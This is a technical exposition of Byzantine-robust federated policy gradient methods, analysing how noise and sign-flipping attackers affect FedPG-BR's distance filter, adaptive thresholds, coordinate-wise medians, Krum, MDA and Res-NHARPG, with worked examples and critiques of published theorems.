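A tester can easily choose noise much larger than honest agents' errors. For CartPole, Fan and colleagues set $\sigma$, their limit on the error of each single-trajectory estimate, to 0.06. A vector of 386 standard normal numbers has a length of about 20, more than 300 times that limit. An attacker would need $s$ near 0.003 to bring the length down to 0.06.

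In high dimensions, a random vector is also almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including that of the gradient. If $S$ is again four times as long as $g$ in the CartPole network, and we ignore the honest agents' errors, the noise tilts the mean by about 45 degrees. The mean's component along the gradient is still $0.7\,\|g\|$, with a standard deviation of only about $0.04\,\|g\|$, so the update practically never points downhill.

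The sideways movement causes the harm, and the amount depends on how $J$ curves in those directions. The smoothness inequality allows for the worst case, where $J$ curves downward with strength $L$ in every direction. If $J$ curves sharply in only a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, most of the noise does almost no harm and the true floor is far lower than the limit.

### Noise that does not average zero

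A random vector need not have mean zero. The basic random-number function in many programming languages returns values between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. An agent that fills its message with such numbers pushes every parameter upwards in every round.

Let $\mu$ be the average vector that each Byzantine agent sends in place of its gradient. The expected mean is now $(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,\mu$. It vanishes where

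$$g=-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mu ,$$

so training can settle at a point where the true gradient is not zero. With three attackers in ten, the gradient at that point has a length of $0.43\,\|\mu\|$. Smaller steps and more rounds only bring the policy closer to this wrong point. If the gradient is nowhere that long, no such point exists and the policy keeps drifting.

For random numbers between 0 and 1 and a model with 386 parameters, $\|\mu\|$ is about 9.8, so the gradient would need a length of about 4.2 to balance the push. If the honest gradients are small by comparison, Adam moves each parameter upwards by an average of about 95 per cent of $\eta$ per step. Over 310 rounds at $\eta=0.001$, every parameter rises by about 0.29, which is some 16 times the shift from zero-mean noise and about as large as the initial weights of small networks often are.

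This attack shares a name with zero-mean Gaussian noise but behaves more like a constant vector. If a paper reports a "random vector" without giving its mean, readers can't tell which of the two attacks it tested.

### When noise helps

A random step can also raise the return. If a step adds noise with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$ in each coordinate of the update, its expected effect on $J$ is approximately

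$$\frac{\eta^2\nu^2}{2}\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2J(\theta),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 J$, is the sum of the curvatures in all coordinate directions. At a peak the curvatures are negative and noise lowers the return. In a trough they are positive, and noise raises it. At a saddle the sum can have either sign, but noise may help even when it is negative. Exactly at the saddle the gradient is zero and plain gradient steps go nowhere. A small random push moves the policy to where the surface slopes, and ordinary steps can then carry it uphill.

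Noise in the update also changes the next round's data, since agents may try actions and reach states they would otherwise have missed. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* mentions that noise might speed up convergence, for example by improving exploration, so its LargeNoise attack uses a variance large enough to outweigh any such benefit.

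A test with weak noise can therefore make an undefended method look robust. Strong noise damages the mean more but is easy to recognise. Noise is hardest to detect when it is about as large as the honest agents' errors, particularly if the true gradient is much smaller than those errors. At $S=\sigma$, with three undetected attackers among ten agents, the simple mean is as reliable as the mean of 4.9 honest agents, compared with 7 if the server removed only the attackers.

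## Filtering gradients by distance: FedPG-BR

FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience), a method by Fan and colleagues, is designed to discard only the three attackers' vectors, leaving the server seven honest gradients to average. Honest agents run the same policy in identical environments, so their estimates should lie close together, and the server discards vectors far from the main group. This works well against large noise, and against flipped gradients while the true gradient is large. As the true gradient shrinks, a flipped gradient moves closer to the honest ones and becomes harder to exclude.

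### The filter step by step

The server starts with a radius $r$ and the $K$ vectors it received:

1. For each vector, it counts how many of the $K$ vectors lie within $r$, including the vector itself. If the count is more than $K/2$, the vector goes on a shortlist.
2. It averages the shortlist and picks the shortlisted vector nearest to that average as a reference.
3. It keeps every vector within $r$ of the reference, shortlisted or not, and discards the rest.

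With ten agents, a vector needs a count of at least six to reach the shortlist. If three attackers send the same vector, far from all the others, its count is at most three, so it is never shortlisted.

The server first filters with a tight radius. If at least $(1-\alpha)K$ vectors remain, it averages them. Otherwise it repeats the three steps with a wider radius of $2\sigma$ and averages the vectors that remain.

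The fallback radius comes from the assumption that each gradient estimate from a single trajectory lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient. An average of such estimates does too, so two honest vectors are never more than $2\sigma$ apart. Since honest agents are a majority, all their vectors make the shortlist. A Byzantine vector can make it only if it lies within $2\sigma$ of at least one honest vector, and therefore within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.

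The tight radius takes account of averaging. An agent that averages $B$ independent trajectories has a typical error of at most $\sigma/\sqrt B$, so honest vectors usually lie much closer together than $2\sigma$. The radius is

$$r=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a chosen failure probability. A standard inequality for sums of random vectors guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every honest vector lies within $r/2$ of the true gradient.

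The server needs a value for $\alpha$ to decide whether it has kept enough vectors. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues set it to 0.3, the exact share of attackers, but an operator would have to guess that share.

The radii for the three test tasks follow from the published settings, with $K=10$ and $\delta=0.6$. The batch size varies slightly between rounds, so the table uses the average. The last column applies to sign flipping with $c=2.5$.

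| Task | Batch size $B$ | $\sigma$ | Tight radius | Flipped gradient passes the tight rule if $\lVert g\rVert$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 16 | 0.06 | $1.32\,\sigma$ | $0.38\,\sigma$ |
| LunarLander | 32 | 0.07 | $0.94\,\sigma$ | $0.27\,\sigma$ |
| HalfCheetah | 48 | 0.9 | $0.76\,\sigma$ | $0.22\,\sigma$ |

### Can the filter lose an honest gradient?

The two rules together can discard an honest gradient, although Fan and colleagues claim they never do. The server decides whether to fall back by counting the vectors it kept, and the count can include Byzantine ones. If six honest vectors and one Byzantine vector lie inside the tight radius, the server counts seven, accepts the result and loses the seventh honest vector.

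The fallback rule can also drop an honest gradient. In one example, the gradient has a single coordinate, its true value is 0 and $\sigma=1$. Six honest agents send 1 and the seventh sends −1. Two attackers send 3 and the third sends 1.2. All ten values reach the shortlist, their average is 1.22, and the attacker's value of 1.2 becomes the reference. The honest value of −1 is 2.2 away from the reference, so the server drops it. The published proof misses this case because it assumes that the worst case is all attackers sending the same vector.

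The damage is still limited, because any reference chosen by the fallback rule lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. Every vector the filter keeps therefore lies within $5\sigma$, not the $3\sigma$ that the paper claims. Honest agents' gradient estimates are also rarely at the edge of the permitted range, because each agent averages many trajectories.

### Sign flipping against the filter

Suppose first that the estimates contain no noise. The honest agents all send $g$ and the attackers send $-2.5\,g$, so the two groups are $3.5\,\|g\|$ apart. The seven honest vectors coincide, so the tight rule always keeps at least seven and the server never falls back. The limits in the table therefore apply. The fallback rule would accept the flipped vectors only if $\|g\|$ were below $2\sigma/3.5$, or about $0.57\,\sigma$.

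Noise changes these limits only slightly. If honest errors are as large as the assumption allows, the tight radius is about 5.3 times the typical error of an honest agent. A flipped vector has 2.5 times that error, so it lies slightly further from the reference. On CartPole this lowers the limit from $0.38\,\sigma$ to about $0.33\,\sigma$.

When the gradient is longer than this length, the server averages seven honest estimates, and their mean is only about 20 per cent noisier than the mean of ten. When it is shorter, all three flipped vectors pass the filter and the expected aggregate is $-0.05\,g$, the same as with no defence. Training should therefore run almost normally until the gradient shrinks to a few tenths of $\sigma$, and then nearly stall. The stall matters little near a good peak, but it could matter a great deal if the initial policy sits on a plateau, where the gradient is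 short although the policy is poor.

The attackers can't evade the filter by raising $c$. A flipped vector passes only if $(1+c)\|g\|\le r$, so three such vectors move the expected average by at most $0.3\,r$ for any $c$. A larger $c$ only lowers the gradient norm above which the server excludes them.

The fallback rule is a bigger weakness. If the server excludes all three attackers and one honest agent with an unlucky batch, only six vectors remain and the server switches to the $2\sigma$ radius, which on HalfCheetah is 2.6 times the tight radius. Flipped gradients can then pass even when the true gradient is as long as $0.57\,\sigma$.

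### Random noise against the filter

The server can easily exclude large noise. On CartPole the fallback radius is 0.12, and a vector of standard normal numbers has a length of about 20, so the server would discard it in almost every round.

To pass the tight rule on CartPole, the noise needs a standard deviation below about 0.004 in each coordinate. Noise about as large as an honest agent's error passes easily but does little harm. Noise just inside the tight radius can be about five times that size. If three attackers send it, the mean becomes less reliable than a single honest agent's gradient, equivalent to 0.6 of an honest agent at best. Even then, the noise typically shifts the aggregate by less than a quarter of $\sigma$, and the shifts cancel over time. An attacker would also need to know the radius to choose this size, and an attacker who knows it has better options than zero-mean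 noise. Fan and colleagues tested two attacks meant to stay inside the filter, the FedPG attack and the variance attack.

### The inner loop

After filtering, a plain policy gradient method would take one step along the aggregate $\mu$ and ask the agents for new gradients. FedPG-BR uses $\mu$ for several steps, which is its form of variance reduction. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that the server broadcast and $\theta_n$ the parameters after $n$ steps. At each step the server runs the current policy itself for a small batch of $b$ trajectories and moves along

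$$v_n=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\bigl[g(\tau_j,\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j,\theta_0)\bigr]+\mu ,$$

where $g(\tau,\theta)$ is the gradient estimate from one trajectory. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round. It uses the same trajectories for both policies, so much of their noise cancels. Adding $\mu$, which comes from a far larger number of trajectories, gives an estimate of the current gradient.

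The factor $\omega_j$ is the probability of trajectory $j$ under $\theta_0$ divided by its probability under $\theta_n$. It corrects for sampling the trajectories with $\theta_n$ instead of $\theta_0$. The environment's dynamics cancel in this ratio, so the server can compute it from the two policies alone. The number of steps is random and averages $B/b$, which is four on CartPole and LunarLander and three on HalfCheetah.

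An error in $\mu$ persists through the whole loop. If $e=\mu-\nabla J(\theta_0)$ is that error, the expected step direction is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_n]=\nabla J(\theta_n)+e .$$

The server cannot remove $e$ with its own trajectories, because it uses them only to estimate how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round. At the first step there has been no change, so the bracket is zero and the server moves along $\mu$. With plain steps of equal size, repeating the same error for four steps moves the policy four times as far as one step does, whereas four independent errors would partly cancel and move it only about twice as far.

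This explains why variance reduction without a filter gives no protection. SVRPG (stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient), one of the undefended methods in the experiments, runs a similar three-step loop, and its server also collects honest trajectories. Under sign flipping, its $\mu$ is about $-0.05\,g$, so $e$ is about $-1.05\,g$, and the loop keeps applying that error until the next round.

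### The convergence theorem

The theorem concerns a policy $\theta_a$ picked at random from those that the server produced over $T$ rounds. Under the assumptions on $\sigma$, on the smoothness of the policy and on the variance of $\omega$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_a)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Psi\,(J^*-J_0)}{T\,B^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2B}\left(\frac1K+12\,\alpha^2V\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is a constant that depends on the smoothness and on $\omega$. The first term is the distance still to climb and vanishes as $T$ grows. Multiplying out the bracket gives a sampling term, which comes from honest noise and shrinks as more agents join, and a Byzantine term, which comes from Byzantine vectors that pass the filter. A corrected proof in the paper's appendix multiplies the entire right-hand side by 4.

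The ratio of the Byzantine term to the sampling term is $12\,\alpha^2KV$, so the correction does not affect it. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $K=10$, the ratio is $10.8\,V$. The $\delta$ used in the experiments gives $V\approx7$ and a ratio of about 76, while the much smaller $\delta$ that the theorem requires gives $V\approx21$ and a ratio of about 230. Even with a single attacker among ten agents, the Byzantine term would be at least 8 times the sampling term. The guarantee for a system under attack therefore depends almost entirely on the Byzantine term. Adding agents shrinks that term if the number of attackers stays fixed, but not if the proportion of attackers stays fixed.

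The guarantee is also loose at the batch sizes used in the experiments. For HalfCheetah, with $B=48$ and the largest permitted $\delta$, the sampling and Byzantine terms add up to about $8\sigma^2$. The theorem then guarantees only a gradient of about $2.8\,\sigma$, or twice that after the correction, however long the agents train. Lowering this limit to $0.1\,\sigma$ would take more than 60,000 trajectories per agent in every round, even without the correction. Sign flipping with $c=2.5$ does far less harm than the bound allows. With the same $\delta$, it passes the tight rule only when the gradient is below about $0.38\,\sigma$. The bound is so much looser partly because it has to cover every possible attack.

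Fan and colleagues convert the bound into the number of trajectories each agent needs to bring the expected squared gradient below $\epsilon$. The first term requires $T$ of order $1/(\epsilon B^{1/3})$, so the total $TB$ is of order $B^{2/3}/\epsilon$. The sampling term requires a batch of order $1/(\epsilon K)$ and the Byzantine term one of order $\alpha^2/\epsilon$. Substituting both gives

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\right).$$

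For one honest agent this is $O(1/\epsilon^{5/3})$, an improvement on the $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ of plain GPOMDP.

The formula makes the attackers' effect look smaller than the theorem does. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $K=10$, $K^{-2/3}$ is 0.22 and the Byzantine part, $\alpha^{4/3}$, is 0.20, so the two seem about equal. With the constants restored, the Byzantine part is 18 times as large as the other at $V\approx7$ and nearly 40 times as large at $V\approx21$. The formula also holds $V$ constant, although the theorem's condition on $\delta$ makes it grow with the logarithm of the batch size.

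### Did the experiments meet the theorem's conditions?

The theorem requires $\delta\le1/(5KB)$. With ten agents, this limit is 0.00125 for CartPole's average batch, 0.0006 for LunarLander's and 0.0004 for HalfCheetah's. The experiments use $\delta=0.6$ on every task, 480 to 1,440 times the limit. At that value, the inequality behind the tight radius guarantees only that all honest vectors are close to the true gradient in at least 40 per cent of rounds, though the true figure is probably much higher because the inequality is conservative.

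For CartPole, no $\delta$ is valid at the average batch size. A second condition, which amounts to $V\le B$, keeps the tight radius from exceeding the fallback radius. With ten agents, no batch size below 20 can satisfy both conditions, and the CartPole batch sizes range from 12 to 20.

A valid $\delta$ would widen the tight radius to about $1.61\,\sigma$ on LunarLander and $1.34\,\sigma$ on HalfCheetah. The experiments used a little under 60 per cent of those values, so their filter was harder for attackers to pass than the one in the theorem, but also more likely to reject an honest vector or to fall back.

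The experiments also depart from the theorem's other assumptions. They use Adam instead of plain steps of limited size, and 4, 8 or 16 server trajectories per inner step instead of one. They also evaluate the current policy after each round instead of one picked at random from the whole run. Such departures are common in machine learning, but because of them, the good results on these tasks are evidence that the filter works in practice, not a test of the theorem.

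### Results on the three standard attacks

Fan and colleagues trained ten agents, three of them Byzantine, on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds, using the same seeds and initial policies for all methods. After each round they ran the server's policy ten times in a test environment and recorded the average return. The limit was 5,000 trajectories on CartPole and 10,000 on LunarLander and HalfCheetah.

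Without attackers, FedPG-BR with one agent did about as well as SVRPG, and both beat GPOMDP. FedPG-BR did significantly better with three agents and better still with ten.

With three attackers, the federated versions of GPOMDP and SVRPG, which average all the vectors they receive, did worse than the same methods with a single agent. In some cases they did not learn at all:

| Task | Random noise | Random action | Sign flipping ($c=2.5$) |
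|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | worse than one agent | no learning | no learning |
| LunarLander | worse than one agent | no learning | no learning |
| HalfCheetah | worse than one agent | no learning | worse than one agent |

FedPG-BR learned in all nine cases. It clearly outperformed a single agent and came close to ten honest agents, as one would expect if the filter removed the three attackers in most rounds. Random action stopped the undefended methods on every task, although it corrupts only the data, not the message. Sign flipping stopped them on two tasks but not on HalfCheetah, even though the expected multiplier is −0.05 on all three. The paper does not explain this difference.

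The comparison with SVRPG is the most informative. Both methods reduce variance with the server's own trajectories and differ mainly in the filter, so the filter very probably accounts for FedPG-BR's better results. It is less clear that measuring distances is the best way to filter, because the experiments include no other robust aggregation rule, such as a coordinate-wise median, which might have passed the same tests. Fan and colleagues also do not report which vectors the server discarded. Flipped vectors should pass the filter when the gradient is short, but the learning curves alone cannot show whether they did.

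### A server that collects its own data

Fan and colleagues give the server its own copy of the environment because of the inner loop. The server uses $b$ trajectories per step for an average of $B/b$ steps, or about $B$ trajectories per round, as many as each agent collects. The server is therefore an additional source of data, which they assume to be honest.

Ganesh and colleagues object to this because it could leak data and compromise privacy. In Fan and colleagues' hospital example, the server would need its own patients. The objection is weaker where a good simulator exists, but then agents can also generate as much experience as they like, so they have less reason to federate.

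Ganesh and colleagues also criticise the assumption that the variance of $\omega$ is bounded, which nobody can verify in practice. $\omega$ is a product of one ratio per action, and a CartPole run can have 500 actions. If each ratio varies independently by only 10 per cent around 1, the variance of the product is about 144. Small steps keep the two policies close and the variance low, but the theorem assumes one bound for every pair of policies.

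Ganesh and colleagues' third criticism is that, even without attackers, using $K$ agents reduces the number of trajectories each agent needs only by a factor of $K^{2/3}$. With ten agents, the reduction is a factor of 4.6 rather than ten, so together they collect more than twice as much data as one agent would need alone. Their own method, Res-NHARPG, needs neither server trajectories nor $\omega$.

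The filter does not depend on the inner loop. The server filters the agents' vectors before the loop begins, and these vectors are ordinary batch averages whose spread depends on $\sigma$ and $B$. The loop does not change that spread within the round. Fan and colleagues write that their framework only works with variance-reduced methods, because the filter relies on controlling the variance, but a server without an environment could apply the same filter and take a single step along the result. The theorem would not cover this version, and Fan and colleagues did not test it.

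### When honest agents differ

The distance filter depends on identical environments even more than averaging does. Suppose the true gradients of two groups of hospitals differ by a fixed distance $D$. Larger batches bring the estimates within each group closer together, but the groups stay $D$ apart while the tight radius shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt B$. Once the radius is well below $D$, the server either treats the smaller group as faulty or finds that no vector has a majority nearby and falls back to the wider radius $2\sigma$. Collecting more data therefore makes the filter more likely to exclude honest agents.

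*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* applies the same two-stage filter where honest agents do differ. The agents are companies that deploy drones over groups of users and compete in auctions to serve them, so the rewards of each depend on the bids of the others. As they learn, their gradients move apart. The method, DAPCR-FedPG, therefore replaces the fixed $\sigma$ with a value that the server recalculates in every round:

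$$\sigma_t=\text{mean}(d)+w\cdot\text{std}(d),$$

where $d$ stands for the distances between all pairs of received vectors and $w$ is a chosen weight. The tight and fallback radii follow from $\sigma_t$ as before.

The main experiment has five companies, two of which add heavy noise to their gradients. DAPCR-FedPG consistently kept three agents. A version with a fixed threshold sometimes kept three and sometimes accepted all five, and its rewards were lower. Training without a filter did worst, with both loss and reward diverging. DAPCR-FedPG also reached similar rewards with no attackers, with one, and with two among six or seven companies. These tests cover only noise, not sign flipping. The server still trains on its own trajectories, which it generates in simulated auctions against copies of an earlier policy.

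Attackers can enlarge the adaptive threshold because the server computes $\sigma_t$ from all the vectors, including the Byzantine ones. This weakness does not show up in these tests. With noise it is harmless as long as the tight rule succeeds. If two of five agents send independent noise of length $S$, much longer than the honest gradients, the average distance between vectors is about $0.74\,S$. With batches of 125, $\delta=0.6$ and $w=0$, the tight radius is about $0.31\,S$, which excludes the noise. The fallback radius would be $1.48\,S$, which would let the noise in.

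Two attackers can do more damage by cooperating. One sends a decoy of very large length $L$, and the other sends a vector of length $0.1\,L$ in any direction it chooses. The decoy raises the average distance to about $0.43\,L$ and the tight radius to at least $0.13\,L$, for any permitted $\delta$ and any nonnegative $w$. The server discards the decoy but keeps the second vector, which moves the average of the four remaining vectors by $0.025\,L$. The attackers can make $L$ as large as they like, so the damage has no limit. With a fixed $\sigma$, FedPG-BR would exclude both vectors, however large the attackers made them.

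## Medians, trimmed means and other robust averages

FedPG-BR's server needs a value for $\sigma$ to set its filter's radius. Several older rules combine the agents' vectors without it. Ganesh and colleagues tested six of them on federated policy gradients:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $K$ received values separately in each coordinate. For even $K$ this is the average of the two middle values, as in *When to Intervene?* (2026), which still uses the median and the trimmed mean as standard defences in federated reinforcement learning.
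- The trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- Mean around median averages the $K-f$ values closest to the median in each coordinate.
- Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its $K-f-1$ nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest total. Blanchard and colleagues' original version counts one neighbour fewer.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the received vectors.
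- Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) looks at every group of $K-f$ vectors, picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it.

The median and the geometric median can be computed without knowing $f$, but the other four rules require at least an upper bound on it. The coordinate-wise rules take little more computation than a mean. MDA can take far more, because the number of groups it has to compare grows quickly, from 120 with three attackers among ten agents to about 4.5 million with 11 among 25. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* therefore ran MDA only when the search was small enough.

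### Ten values in one coordinate

Suppose the true gradient is 1.0 in one coordinate and seven honest agents send 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1.0. In a sign-flipping attack, three other agents each send −2.5. In a random-noise attack, the three send 3.0, −2.0 and 0.5 in place of their gradients.

| Rule | Sign flipping | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | −0.05 | 0.85 |
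| Median | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| Mean around median | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MDA | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The geometric median is missing because in one coordinate it is the same as the median.

Sign flipping puts all three false values at the bottom of the list, so the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The trimmed mean does slightly worse because it discards the three highest values, which are honest, along with the three flipped ones. MDA and mean around median recover the honest average because the flipped values are far from the rest. Krum also recovers it, though partly by luck, since it can only output a value that some agent sent.

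The noise values fall on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancel, so even the simple mean has only a small error. MDA and mean around median do marginally worse than the mean here because they keep the false 0.5, which is similar to the honest values, and drop the honest 1.6 as an outlier.

A median is therefore more vulnerable to modest errors that all point the same way than to large errors in both directions.

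### When every false value lies on one side

Attackers can push a median only so far. Suppose there are many agents, the honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and 30 per cent of all messages lie below every honest one. The median then has 20 of the honest 70 per cent below it, which puts it about $0.57\,s$ under the honest average. The trimmed mean ends up about $0.69\,s$ under that average. Making the false values more extreme moves neither estimate. But if the true gradient in that coordinate is positive and less than $0.57\,s$, the median has the wrong sign.

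Independent sign-flippers can't reach this limit when the signal is weak, because their own estimates are noisy too. If the gradient is a quarter of $s$, about 60 per cent of honest messages are positive. About 40 per cent of the flipped ones are also positive, because they come from estimates that were negative by chance. With 30 per cent attackers, 54 per cent of all messages are positive, and so is the median in a large federation. The factor $c$ doesn't affect this result, because it changes a message's size but not its sign. As long as flippers are a minority, most messages have the same sign as most honest ones, whatever the value of $c$.

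The median pays for this in reliability. For bell-shaped errors and a gradient much smaller than $s$, its equivalent number of honest agents is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,K(1-2\alpha)^2 .$$

With ten agents and no attackers, the median of this coordinate is as accurate as the mean of 6.4 honest agents, because a median uses the data less efficiently than a mean. If three of the ten flip their signs, the server still avoids a reversal, but it learns only about as much in this coordinate as it would from one honest agent. These figures come from a large-$K$ approximation, so they are rough for ten agents.

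When attackers send zero-mean random vectors in place of gradients, the corresponding number is $(2/\pi)K(1-\alpha)^2$, or 3.1 for three attackers among ten, whatever the size of the noise. The simple mean is more reliable than the median while the noise is less than about 1.7 times an honest agent's error, and much less reliable once the noise is large. Increasing the noise therefore makes a test harder for the mean but hardly any harder for the median. Fang and colleagues draw each coordinate of their noise vectors with a variance of 1,000, a standard deviation of about 32, so a vector with 386 coordinates has a length of about 620. MDA should exclude such vectors in practically every round and average the seven honest ones, which here is better than taking a median.

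To shift a median as far as possible, attackers must know which side to aim for, or at least all choose the same side. Random noise can do this by accident. In Fan and colleagues' CartPole settings, honest errors are at most about 0.003 per coordinate on average, so random numbers between 0 and 1 nearly all lie above the honest values. In every round, these numbers would shift the simple mean by about 0.15 per coordinate but the median by less than 0.002.

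### Measuring robustness with one number

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* introduced a definition that covers all six rules. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\lambda)$-resilient averaging if, for any $K$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and any group $S$ of $K-f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_K)-\bar x_S\|\;\le\;\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\| ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the group. The server doesn't know which group is honest, so the inequality has to hold for every possible one. When $S$ is the honest group, it says that the output misses the honest average by at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. If all honest agents send the same vector, the output must equal that vector.

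No rule can have $\lambda$ below $f/(K-f)$. Suppose $K-f$ agents send 0 and $f$ agents send 1. The honest group could be the agents that sent 0, which has diameter 0, so the rule has to output 0. But the honest group could also be the $f$ agents that sent 1 and $K-2f$ of the others. Its average would then be $f/(K-f)$ and its diameter 1, so the rule's error would be $f/(K-f)$ times the diameter.

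The table gives the published values of $\lambda$ for three attackers. In the formulas, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt d$ and $2\sqrt{K-f}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Rule | $\lambda$ | 10 agents, $d=1$ | 10 agents, $d=386$ | 1,000 agents, $d=386$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | $2f/(K-f)$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.006 |
| Geometric median | $1+(K-f)/\sqrt{K(K-2f)}$ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
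| Trimmed mean | $f\Delta/(K-f)$ | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Krum | $1+\sqrt{(K-f)/(K-2f)}$ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Median | $K\Delta/(2(K-f))$ | 0.71 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Mean around median | $2f\Delta/(K-f)$ | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.12 |

Ganesh and colleagues call MDA, the trimmed mean and mean around median order-optimal because, with a fixed number of attackers, their $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero roughly as fast as the lower limit does as the federation grows. This ranking can mislead anyone running a small federation. With ten agents, mean around median has the worst $\lambda$ in the table despite being order-optimal, and the geometric median, which is not order-optimal, has the second best.

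The factor $\Delta$ arises from treating coordinates separately. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the underlying weakness, that an attack vector can be small in every coordinate and still have a large overall length. $\Delta$ stops growing with $K$ only when there are more than about $d/4$ honest agents, which is 97 for the 386-parameter CartPole policy and 1,249 for Fan and colleagues' LunarLander policy. With fewer honest agents, the bounds for the two coordinate-wise averages improve more slowly than "order-optimal" suggests.

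The rules that are not order-optimal do not remove outliers and average the rest. Krum outputs a single agent's vector, so its typical error stays that of one agent however many join. The median can be far from the honest average even without attackers. If just under half the honest agents send 1 in some coordinate and the rest send 0, the honest average is almost 0.5 and the median is 0. Recruiting more agents doesn't help if their estimates have the same lopsided distribution, as policy gradients often do, for instance when a reward is rare and most batches contain none. With symmetric errors, the median does become more accurate as agents join, and the worst-case $\lambda$ is too pessimistic.

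These values of $\lambda$ are upper bounds, and some are loose. In one dimension the geometric median and the median are the same, yet the formulas give them different values, 2.1 and 0.71. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest vectors, so it is exact by construction. For three attackers among ten, no rule can have $\kappa^*$ below 0.75. Their bounds place Krum between 1.3 and 10.2, and MultiKrum between 3 and 7.8 when it averages the seven vectors with the best Krum scores. Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum, but these ranges overlap too much to show which has the better worst case.

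### A geometric median in plain policy gradient learning

The simplest way to use a robust average is to put it in place of the mean and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, do this with the geometric median. They rely on a known property. If a share $1-\beta$ of the vectors lies within distance $r$ of some point, the geometric median lies within $C_\beta r$ of that point, where

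$$C_\beta=\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1-2\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.3$, $C_\beta$ is 3.5. It grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches one half.

Their theorem guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. One of its error terms vanishes with more rounds and another with longer trajectories. The remaining term is proportional to the squared error of the agents' estimates and shrinks only if each agent collects more trajectories per round. The published theorem multiplies this squared error by $2C_\beta$, but squaring the distance bound gives $2C_\beta^2$. The second factor is more than six times the first in their experiment, because two of the five agents are attackers, so the theorem needs $\beta>0.4$ and $C_\beta$ is above 6.

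In the experiment, five agents learn to navigate to five landmarks. Each attacker sends either the "inverse" of its gradient, presumably $-g$, or a random vector of unstated size. The version using a simple mean failed under both attacks, while the geometric median improved the average reward. With $c=1$ and identical tasks, the mean would still point in the right direction on average, but it would be only as reliable as 0.2 honest agents. This may be why it failed.

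However, each agent was rewarded for reaching its own landmark, whereas the proof assumes that every honest gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, estimates the whole team's gradient. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for the rule in a setting the theorem doesn't cover.

### Res-NHARPG: shrinking the honest spread

A robust average with a fixed $\lambda$ can still become arbitrarily accurate if the honest vectors get closer together. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) used this idea in supervised learning, combining the geometric median with variance reduction. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, this reduces the random error about fourteenfold if the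 model does not change.

That paper's image-recognition tests support combining resilient rules with momentum. With five Byzantine workers among 15 or 25 and momentum of 0.99, the rules came close to the accuracy of attack-free training under all four attacks tested, including sign flipping. Without momentum, some attacks still seriously reduced accuracy under the same rules.

Momentum has a drawback, which is that it mixes in gradients of policies the agents no longer use. Ganesh and colleagues' method, Resilient Normalized Hessian-Aided Recursive Policy Gradient (Res-NHARPG), corrects for this. In round $t$, each honest agent computes

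$$h_t=\left(1-\frac1t\right)\bigl[h_{t-1}+\hat H_t(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})\bigr]+\frac1t\,g_t$$

and sends $h_t$ to the server. Here $g_t$ is a GPOMDP estimate from one new trajectory, and $\hat H_t$ estimates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random point on the line between the previous parameters and the current ones.
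2. It runs the policy at that point for one trajectory and uses it to estimate how much the gradient changed over the last step. Because the point is random, this estimate is correct on average even if the Hessian varies along the line.
3. It adds the change to its old estimate $h_{t-1}$, which brings that estimate up to date.
4. It runs the current policy for another trajectory and mixes in the new gradient with weight $1/t$.

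The agent never has to store the Hessian, which would have $d^2$ entries. Automatic differentiation gives its product with the last step directly.

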